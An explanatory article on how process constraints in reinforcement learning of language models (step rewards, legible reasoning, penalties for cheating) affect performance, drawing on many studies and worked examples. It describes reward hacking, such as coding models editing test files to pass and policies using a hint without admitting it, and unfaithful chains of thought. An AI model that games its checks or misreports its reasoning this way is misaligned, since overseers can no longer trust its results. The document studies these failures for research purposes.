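# Predicting whether a process constraint will help or hurt task performance

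## Process constraints and how their effect on performance is measured

A process constraint is a demand on how an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a task, not only on the result. A developer might reward a language model for each correct step of a solution, require that its written reasoning stay readable, or penalize it for tampering with the tests that grade its code. Developers usually add such constraints for safety or oversight, because someone who can follow the steps is more likely to notice when a system gets good scores by bad means. The constraints raised performance in some experiments and lowered it in others, so developers who compete on performance have reason to want to know which to expect. Predicting the effect requires a rough understanding of how training works and a decision about what counts as performance.

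### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Most of these constraints act during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. In the cycle Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, a checker rates them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The cycle repeats, often thousands of times. The checker can be a person, a program that compares answers with a key, or a second model, and it may judge the steps as well as the result.

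*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy produces a group of responses to the same prompt, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a policy makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a weight of roughly +1.7 and each failing attempt roughly −0.6. The update makes the passing attempts more likely, in proportion to their weights. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and that problem has no influence on the update.

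This calculation does not depend on why an attempt passed. If one of the two successes came from a flaw in the checker, the update reinforces it as strongly as the real solution. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts".

### Three families of constraint

Step-by-step feedback is the most familiar kind of process constraint. A mathematics teacher who marks every line of a solution practices process supervision, while one who marks only the final answer practices outcome supervision. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, applied process supervision to a language model. They asked people to find the first major mistake in each of the model's solutions, then labeled every step before it as correct and every step from the mistake onward as incorrect. They used these labels to train a reward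 model, which learns to predict the checker's verdict and can then score new solutions without a person.

Another family of constraints applies to the text of a model's reasoning. Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimeters. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 13, adds the three lengths and answers 30. Developers may want a chain of thought to have either of two easily confused properties, faithfulness and legibility.

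Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A manager who hires a friend's son because of the friendship, then writes a memo about the son's qualifications, has given an unfaithful account even if everything in the memo is true. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. They give an example of an unfaithful explanation from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, which was asked to add 36 and 59. Other researchers traced the model's internal workings and found that it reached the answer partly through something like a lookup table, which matched "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" to a rough total. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

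*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines legible reasoning as reasoning that is "clear and easy to check" for a reader. A neatly written recipe is legible even if it doesn't describe what the cook did. On the rating scale in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a confused or wrong chain of thought can still get the top legibility score if the user can follow it. Emmons and colleagues also point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet fully read a model's internal computation as a train of reasoning. Developers who want to train for faithfulness therefore have to reward a proxy for it.

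Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, show that a readable text may reveal little about how much each step affects the answer. In one model's solution to a geometry problem, they found two similar, perfectly legible steps that each proposed there might be an error and suggested where to look. The researchers restarted the solution many times from just before and just after each step and counted how often the model arrived at its original answer. One step made no difference, while the other raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

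The remaining family of constraints is aimed at cheating, which includes shortcuts and reward hacking. A shortcut is a way to earn reward without doing the task as intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognized cows by the grass around them, and compares them with a student who learns a chapter by rote and does well on a multiple-choice exam. The problem shows up only when the test changes, for example when the cow is on a beach or a question requires understanding. Reward hacking is a narrower term for earning reward through a flaw in the grading, as when a student gets hold of the answer key. To discourage it, a developer can subtract reward whenever a monitor detects the exploit, instruct the model not to use it, or block access to the flaw.

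These families can overlap. A monitor that checks the chain of thought for signs of cheating both penalizes reward hacking and puts pressure on the written reasoning.

### Why "did it help?" has several answers

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and true performance is how well the system does the intended task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which both are easy to compute. The model receives one file with an arithmetic puzzle, which asks for a target number to be made from a given set of numbers, and a second file with the test. It can write to both files. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 only if the model's expression reaches the original target under the original rules. The paper defines reward hacking as a proxy reward of 1 with a true reward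 of 0.

A larger, invented example shows how this affects the question of whether a constraint helped. A coding model trains on programming problems, each with a test file that the model can edit. After training, an evaluator gives it 100 new problems and scores its solutions in two ways. With the tests open, the evaluator runs whatever test file the model leaves behind. With the tests locked, the evaluator replaces that file with a clean copy and adds some tests the model never saw. The developer trains three versions of the model, one with no constraint, one with a penalty for changing what a test checks, and one with a cruder penalty for touching the test file at all, even to run it.

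| Training run (invented figures) | Problems passed, tests open | Problems passed, tests locked | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 95 | 55 | 100 |
| Penalty for changing what a test checks | 72 | 70 | 120 |
| Penalty for any contact with the test file | 50 | 48 | 120 |

The narrow penalty lowered the open score by 23 problems. It raised the locked score by 15, because much of the training in the unconstrained run had reinforced editing the tests rather than programming. Training with the penalty took a fifth more compute, because a monitor had to inspect every attempt. The model may also need more compute to run after training, if real solutions take longer to write than doctored tests. The clumsy penalty stopped the cheating just as effectively but made the model worse at programming, because running tests is how programmers find their mistakes. So saying that a constraint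 raises or lowers performance is meaningful only if the measure is specified.

Locking the tests is part of measurement when the evaluator does it for the final score, but it is a process constraint with its own drawbacks when the developer does it while the model works. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, hiding the tests cut cheating to near zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, whereas making the tests read-only preserved legitimate performance.

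People in AI safety call the performance or money lost by making a system safer an alignment tax. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, separates three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, a development tax is the effort and expense of the safety work, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike also proposes converting lost performance into money by estimating how much extra computation at the time of use would make up for it. If the safer model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better attempt to match the other model, the tax is 100%. A negative alignment tax, a phrase used in OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), means that the safer system also performs better. In the invented example, the narrow penalty has a negative performance tax and a positive development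 tax, which a developer would have to weigh against each other.

Even measures of true performance can give different results. Uesato and colleagues measured how often models gave wrong final answers, and how often right answers came from reasoning with at least one faulty step. The rates of wrong answers were similar, at 23.5% for a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone and 22.3% for a model trained to imitate worked human solutions. Among the right answers, the share with a faulty step was 19.8% for the first model and 11.4% for the second. The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a fault, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Still, a tutoring company and a company that needs only the final answers could reasonably draw opposite conclusions about whether the extra supervision was worth paying for.

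### The comparison that isolates the effect

To attribute a change in performance to a constraint, a researcher needs to compare the same model, data and compute with and without it, using a score that shortcuts cannot inflate. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) has a good design to follow, although it varied the quality of the checker and not a process constraint. Zhang trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks. One was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through, and the other for passing about a hundred generated tests per task. Everything else was identical, including the random seeds, and Zhang scored both versions on fresh tasks with the stricter kind of test. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On the fresh tasks, the strictly graded model finished 0.20 points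 ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74, so there may have been no difference. The training reward alone would have been badly misleading. The runs lasted only 400 steps, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

When a constraint itself uses compute, comparing models at "the same compute" requires deciding whether to count it. In the invented example, the developer could hold the number of training steps equal and report the monitor's compute separately, or could equalize total compute by giving the unconstrained model a fifth more training. Both comparisons are defensible, but they measure different things, and a constraint that improves performance at equal steps might reduce it at equal total compute.

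It is also not always obvious what "without the constraint" should mean. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (OpenAI, 2023) compared reward models that were trained on identical sets of solutions and differed only in their supervision. It tested two forms of outcome supervision. One checked only the final answer, so it gave full credit to right answers that rested on wrong reasoning. The other used a larger reward model to judge the outcome, which gave such answers less credit and produced a noticeably better reward model. Process supervision beat both, but the size of its lead depends on which one is the baseline, and the researchers could not say which baseline was more appropriate.

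Restoring the test file does not fully prevent inflated scores, because a model can still write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving coding agents visible tests that exercise a program's features one at a time and holding back tests that combine the same features. Most agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their held-out scores differed widely. Anthropic's agent Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong because an agent that lacked the skill to make the features work together would produce the same gap. This ambiguity matters less for judging a constraint, since the held-out score reflects how well the program works in either case.

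Measuring the effect of a process constraint requires a second training run without the constraint, because accuracy can rise during training for other reasons. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards. Its accuracy on a standard set of problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The cause is still in dispute, but one possible explanation is that the problems had appeared in the model's earlier training data. A researcher who added a process constraint to that model and compared only its accuracy before and after training could have credited the constraint with about twenty points that random rewards would also have produced. Models from other families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

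Chance also affects the results. In another experiment from the same survey, ten training runs differed only in their random seed, and five of them collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the checker approved. A single pair of runs could have shown a collapse or no problem at all. Gupta and Joshi therefore ask researchers to report a trusted score beside the training reward, and to use several seeds and more than one family of models. Researchers have largely not met the last request. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi also found few trained policies larger than 32 billion parameters.

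## Theory: when a constraint can raise or lower performance

If training always found the policy π with the highest expected score J(π), a process constraint could never improve performance. A constraint rules out some of the policies a model could have learned, or makes them less rewarding. Any policy learned under the constraint was also available without it, so its expected score can at most equal that of the best policy overall.

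The argument is valid, so if a constraint raises performance, one of the premises must be false. The score that training optimizes may differ from true performance, as it did for the hypothetical coding model that edited its own tests. Training may miss the best policy because it searches imperfectly or has too little data, and the constraint may lead it to a better policy than it would otherwise find. Or evaluation conditions may differ from training conditions. A gain that comes from a flawed score should vanish once the developer fixes the grading, a gain from poor search should shrink with more training, and a gain from changed conditions should vanish if the evaluation resembles the training.

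Feedback on steps can help when search is poor. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 attempts contain no success, and then GRPO learns nothing from them. *QuestA* (2025) proves a general version of this. Now suppose the solution has two halves and the model gets each half right once in 100 tries. A checker that rewards a correct first half gives a reward about once in 100 attempts. Once the model reliably gets the first half right, it also completes the solution about once in 100 attempts. The feedback makes a nearly hopeless problem learnable, even though a perfect optimizer would do just as well without it.

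### A hint that is only sometimes right

A simple model shows how a change between training and evaluation can determine whether a constraint helps or hurts. Suppose a policy trains on arithmetic problems, each with a hint that proposes an answer. The hint is right with probability p in training and q at evaluation. The policy can repeat the hint, or ignore it and solve the problem, which succeeds at rate s. Training rewards right answers, so a policy that has to choose one method will follow the hint whenever p is greater than s. It then scores q at evaluation. If the developer forbids using the hint, the policy scores s instead, so the constraint changes evaluation accuracy by s − q.

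Let p be 0.75 and s be 0.60. The hints in an arithmetic experiment from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) also have an accuracy of 0.75.

| Hint accuracy at evaluation (q) | Policy that follows the hint | Policy that solves honestly | Effect of forbidding the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 75% | 60% | −15 points |
| 0.60 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 60% | +40 points |

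The training reward is 15 points lower with the constraint in every row, so the developer cannot tell from the training curve whether the constraint helps or hurts true performance. It helps if the hint would be less reliable in use than honest solving (q < s), hurts if the hint would be more reliable (q > s), and makes no difference if q = s. A doctored test file is an extreme case because it always earns the training reward (p = 1) but never solves the real task (q = 0). Forbidding it raises true performance by s.

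The constraint helps more as the model's ability rises, until the model is good enough to ignore the hint. With p at 0.75 and q at 0.20, forbidding the hint adds 10 percentage points for a model that solves 30% of problems without it, and 40 points for one that solves 60%. It adds nothing for a model that solves 80%, because that model would not have followed the hint anyway.

The model's biggest omission is a policy that combines both sources. Suppose a policy solves each problem itself and consults the hint only when it detects that its solution has failed. If hints are equally reliable on easy and hard problems, its training accuracy is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75, or 90%. This beats pure hint-following, so a good optimizer would select it. At q = 0.20 it still scores 68%, against 60% for honest solving alone. Forbidding the hint lowers this policy's accuracy by 30 points in training and by 8 points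 at q = 0.20, and no value of q makes the constraint helpful. The original model still applies to a policy that can't detect its failures. To predict whether the constraint will help or hurt, a developer therefore also needs to know how well the policy detects its mistakes.

The calculation also treats s as fixed, although a policy that must solve problems honestly gets practice that one that follows hints does not. So s should be the success rate after constrained training, which the developer may not know in advance. The calculation also assumes that the ban works. With a fallible monitor, a policy gives up cheating only if honest work earns more reward on average. It did in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), where the expected reward under a 90%-accurate monitor was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem.

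### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate steps, usually to speed up learning without changing what the model ends up doing, but the added rewards can teach the wrong behavior. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that has to travel along a row of positions to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so riding back and forth earns 1 point per round trip, indefinitely. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their learning agent rode in circles around its starting point. A Brown University lecture (2024) describes a similar case, in which a soccer robot given a bonus for getting the ball learns to touch it repeatedly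 and never tries to score.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough estimate of how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number at or slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the bicycle example, the four positions before the goal could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns a net 2 points, but a move back now costs 4, so a round trip costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

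The proof is mostly cancellation. Take γ = 1 and add up the extra rewards along a path from s₀ to s_T:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel, and the starting state doesn't depend on the policy. If the final potential is zero, every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) covers endless tasks, where discounting makes the final term vanish. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that for tasks that end, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero. Under these conditions, the ranking is preserved even if the potentials are poor guesses.

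Most step rewards for language models lack this property. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 0.1 for each correct step of a solution. To make this potential-based, the developer would have to subtract all the accumulated reward at the end, so that a three-step solution and a ten-step solution with the same answer receive the same total. In practice the model usually keeps the reward, so ten correct steps receive more than three. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses can favor longer attempts, and that even a bonus given only once can change which attempts score best. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that several studies found models trained on mathematics padded their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote very few steps, without getting more answers right.

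Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it for extra rewards that depend on transitions between states: only potential-based ones are guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer assumes nothing else about the task. Other transition-based rewards may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would need to know something about that task to be sure.

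Since potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, it can help only by improving the search. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as starting with different estimates of each action's value. The guarantee also makes shaping of this kind useless against reward hacking. If the best policy under the proxy reward is to edit the tests, it remains the best after any amount of shaping. A penalty for cheating has to change which policy is best, so it cannot come with this guarantee.

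### Whether outcome feedback is harder to learn from

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a learner needs only modestly more examples with a single verdict at the end than with feedback on each step, even though step feedback seems to contain much more information. Their method is like working out supermarket prices from receipts that list the items but show only the total, which is possible with enough varied baskets. The learner takes a fixed collection of attempts, each with a total reward, and finds the step rewards whose sums best fit those totals. It can then run any algorithm designed for step feedback on the reconstructed rewards.

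For any policy, the error in its estimated score is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts in the data, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage, or how much more often the policy of interest might take some step than the policy that produced the data. Quadrupling the data halves the error bound. Doubling the number of steps, with coverage held constant, requires about eight times as much data for the same bound. Having only outcomes can therefore still substantially increase the data needed, but the requirement grows as a power of H, not exponentially.

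Surprisingly, C concerns single steps. Consider a task with 20 steps and two choices at each, and data from a policy that chooses at random. A particular sequence turns up about once in a million attempts, but each choice turns up half the time. Jia and colleagues showed that good coverage of steps is enough for learning from totals, although earlier analyses suggested that it would require good coverage of whole sequences. The proof relies on many different histories passing through the same state. If the learner overestimated one step and underestimated a later one, the errors might cancel in a single attempt, but they could not keep cancelling when many different histories lead to the same state.

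The theorem assumes that the data already exist, that the total is a sum of step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that a state contains everything relevant about the past. Most reinforcement learning of language models violates the first assumption, because the model generates new attempts as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to that setting and again found that outcome feedback is almost as good as step feedback when coverage is good and the learner's class of value functions is rich enough. They also constructed two-step tasks showing that outcome feedback is not enough in general. When the rewards in these tasks depend on d unknown numbers, the number of attempts a learner needs grows roughly as d² with step feedback but exponentially in d with outcome feedback.

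Jia and colleagues also examined a popular way to derive step feedback from outcomes. The developer samples many completions of an unfinished solution and measures how often they reach a right answer. Rewarding the model with this success rate after every step can favor the worse approach. Suppose one approach has a 90% chance of success after its first step and still 90% after its second. A harder approach has a 50% chance after its first step, but a particular second step makes success certain. The rewards total 1.8 and 1.5, so the model is rewarded more for the first approach, even though it fails 10% of the time. Rewarding the change in the success rate fixes this. If the rate was 40% at the start, the first approach's reward totals 0.5 and the harder one's totals 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.

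A step's advantage is how much taking it improves expected success. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding exact advantages leaves the best policy unchanged, because of the same cancellation as in potential-based shaping, with the success rate as the potential. They also constructed a task in which rewarding the success rate itself lowers the score by at least a third of the maximum possible. If a step reward lowers performance, developers should therefore check how it was computed before blaming step feedback in general.

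### When outcome training teaches a model to check steps

A model might learn to track whether steps are valid without being rewarded for it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models that judge solutions. The judge reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes a chain of thought, labels each step as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right, whatever the step labels are.

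Their main result uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. Let Z be the judge's chain of thought, Y the true validity of the steps and D the true verdict. Let R be the judge's internal representation of the solution before it starts to write. The information that the chain of thought carries about the steps, beyond what is already in R, satisfies

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(e) − H(D | Y, R),

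where e is the judge's error rate and H_b(e) is the entropy of an event with that probability. The first term on the right is large if the judge cannot guess the verdict at a glance. The second is small if the judge is usually right. The third is small if the validity of the steps nearly settles whether the solution succeeds.

Suppose the verdict initially has 1 bit of uncertainty, like a coin toss. The judge ends up wrong 5% of the time, which corresponds to 0.29 bits, and 0.1 bits of uncertainty would remain for someone who knew which steps were valid. The bound is then 1 − 0.29 − 0.1, or about 0.6 bits. If a superficial cue, such as the length of the solution, reduces the initial uncertainty to 0.3 bits, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Fan and colleagues expect weaker learning about steps in such cases. They expect the same when training fails to reduce errors, when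 steps and outcomes are loosely connected, or when the judge is too weak to reason step by step.

A chain of thought that contained only the correct verdict would satisfy the inequality, because knowing that a solution fails already gives some information about its steps. The inequality therefore doesn't show that the judge must find the faulty step. The evidence that judges learn to find it comes from experiments. After training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of locating the first error in a mathematical solution. On tasks for AI agents, where a failure may come from something the agent never did, the average gains for three models were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept its improved verdicts later in training, but its step judgments got worse. Fan and colleagues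 suspect that it had learned a shortcut.

If these findings about judging solutions also apply to writing them, separate feedback on steps should add little when the right outcome is hard to guess and depends closely on valid steps. It should add more when a model can reach the right outcome without valid steps.

### Why removing a misleading feature can lower accuracy

Some constraints remove a feature that a model should not rely on, such as the grass in pictures of cows. Removing the feature hurts performance if it holds information that the model cannot get elsewhere. Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removal can hurt even if the feature is entirely redundant.

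In the simplest example, a model has to predict y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ from two core (genuine) features, z₁ and z₂. There is also a spurious feature, s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the analysis assumes that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in some simple settings.

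Without s, the smallest solution puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With s, the model can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. Using s therefore gives z₂ a weight of α, even though z₂ did not vary in training. The true weight of z₂ is 2. Removing s replaces α with 0, which increases the error if α is between 0 and 4, because α is then closer to 2 than 0 is.

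| α | Prediction with s, for z₁ = z₂ = 1 | Prediction without s | True value | Effect of removing s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Error rises from 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Error rises from 1 to 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Error falls from 3 to 2 |

The general result covers linear models with noiseless data and more features than examples. Removing the spurious feature tends to hurt if it relates to the target in the same way in the directions that the training data cover and in those they miss. The effect also depends on which of the missing directions are common at evaluation. A developer therefore cannot predict the effect from the correlation between the feature and the target. Khani and Liang proved that removal is not guaranteed to help even when the two are independent in the dataset. They also showed that removing one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another.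 In an example with two such features, this raised the weight on the remaining one from 2/3 to 1. Blocking one way of cheating might similarly increase a model's use of another, although the theorem does not cover that case.

Their experiments used nonlinear models on two of three datasets and found small average losses of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.1 points, but large differences between groups. One task was to detect lipstick in photographs of celebrities, with earrings as the spurious feature. Without that feature, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people who wore only earrings and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people who wore both, so whether removing it helped or hurt depended on who was in the test set. On a dataset of paired handwritten digits, the loss shrank with more training data, which fits the explanation that the spurious feature was making up for missing examples. They also recovered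 much of the loss on two of the datasets by using the original model to label extra examples and then training the restricted model on those labels.

### Predictions and their limits for language models

| Result | A constraint should help when | It should hurt or add little when |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted options | The training score, the search or the match with evaluation conditions is poor | All of these are sound |
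| Hint model | The shortcut beats honest solving in training and does worse at evaluation | The shortcut stays reliable, or the policy uses it only where honest solving fails |
| Potential-based shaping | The potentials guide the search toward good solutions | The reward builds up with length or repetition |
| Statistical comparisons | Outcomes leave the learner unable to explore, or the algorithm uses them badly | Coverage is good and the algorithm can reconstruct step rewards |
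| Outcome training of judges | The judge can guess outcomes, or steps and outcomes are loosely connected | Correct verdicts depend on checking steps |
| Removal of a spurious feature | The feature misleads in situations that the training data missed | Data are scarce and the feature is a good guide to those situations |

Some of these results apply poorly to language models. The theorem on outcome feedback requires different histories to lead to the same state. When a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the state is normally the whole text so far, so this never happens. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then becomes essentially the same as coverage of whole sequences, and the amount of data in the bound can become enormous. The theorem therefore cannot settle whether step feedback is better than outcome feedback for long chains of thought.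 This doesn't show that step feedback would be better, because it also suffers from poor coverage. The theorem also treats each step's reward as a share of the final reward, but people who label steps usually judge whether each one is correct, and a solution can reach the right answer through an incorrect step.

Potential-based shaping has no effect in the simplest form of GRPO, where each response receives one total reward. All the responses in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping shifts their totals by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes the shift. Shaping can speed up learning only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps. *Length Value Model* (2026) advises against retraining the model that supplies the potentials while the policy is learning, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply to potentials that change along with the policy.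 Other researchers have extended the guarantee to some changing potentials, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that arbitrary bonuses that vary over time do not qualify.

The theory of spurious features and the hint model both assume that the developer can remove the shortcut. Khani and Liang trained their restricted models without the feature, but a language model penalized for mentioning a hint still has the hint in its prompt. It may learn to solve the problem without the hint, or it may learn to use the hint without mentioning it, in which case its accuracy will match that of an unconstrained policy.

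## Experiments with feedback on each reasoning step

Most experiments on step feedback use mathematics, where a program can check the answers and people can mostly agree on whether a step is valid. The results of two early studies seemed to conflict on whether the feedback improves accuracy, partly because the studies compared different things.

### The two founding studies

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. They compared a model that imitated worked solutions with one that learned from final answers, and the two had similar rates of wrong answers. This was not a clean test of step feedback, because the first model was given thousands of worked solutions and the second only five.

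In other, closer comparisons, every model began by imitating human solutions. Each model wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and a reward model helped select one. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, while a process reward model learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct.

| Training after imitation | Reward model used for selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
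|---|---|---|---|
| None | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| None | Process | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcome reward model | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on process reward model | Process | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The differences in the last column are too small to interpret. The 3.8%, for example, would be 0.5% if both annotators had to find a fault and 7.1% if one was enough.

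The two reward models performed so similarly in part because the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

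*Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, used a stronger base model, GPT-4, and harder problems from the competition dataset MATH. People marked each step of the model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the work they stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from their current process reward model, since these had to contain a mistake the reward model had missed. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

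For the main test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. Each reward model picked one solution per problem, and the researchers graded only that solution's final answer. The process reward model's choices were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. Its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. It scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%.

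The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the process reward model, and its solutions were sampled at random. But process supervision also did better at every dataset size in the smaller experiment, where both models were trained on the same solutions, so the difference in training data can't explain the whole lead.

The researchers then tested the methods on 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining. With 100 solutions per question to choose from, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome reward model did worse than majority voting on all three Advanced Placement exams (calculus, chemistry and physics). In calculus it got 68.9%, against 80.0% for voting and 86.7% for the process reward model, although that exam had only 45 questions.

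Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict with the DeepMind results mainly to the amount of step feedback. Uesato and colleagues had about 10,000 step labels, and PRM800K has roughly 80 times as many. The OpenAI experiments suggest that a small amount of process supervision gives results similar to those from a large amount of outcome supervision, and that process supervision outperforms outcome supervision as the number of labels grows.

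The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. If almost every attempt at a hard problem contains a mistake, marking another attempt as wrong gives a reward model little information, while marking where the first mistake occurs gives it much more. Many solutions to MATH problems also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and outcome labels mark these as correct. The studies differed in labels, problems and base models at once, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed. Model size is the least likely explanation, since process supervision also helped the OpenAI researchers' much smaller models.

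### Ranking solutions and rewarding them

The OpenAI researchers did not use the step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their claim of a negative alignment tax therefore applies to using a checker to choose among finished solutions. They didn't show that rewarding steps during training improves the model being trained.

A checker that ranks solutions well can still be a poor source of training reward. When it ranks, it chooses among solutions the policy has already written, so a flaw in the checker does harm only if one of those solutions triggers it. If its scores are used as the training reward, each update makes solutions that trigger the flaw more likely. The policy may soon produce text unlike the checker's training data, where the checker's scores are least reliable.

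Uesato and colleagues used a process reward model both to select solutions and to train the policy. Selection alone gave 14.1% wrong answers, and adding training reduced this to 12.9%. When the policy had to give a single answer with no selection, training on process scores cut errors from 41.1% to 34.4%. Training on final answers did almost as well, at 35.0%, and training on the outcome reward model did better, at 31.2%. The training method gave the policy little opportunity to exploit the reward model. In each of at most five rounds, it generated 96 candidates for each next step, kept the best, and trained the policy to imitate the completed solutions.

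### How a policy earns step reward without solving more problems

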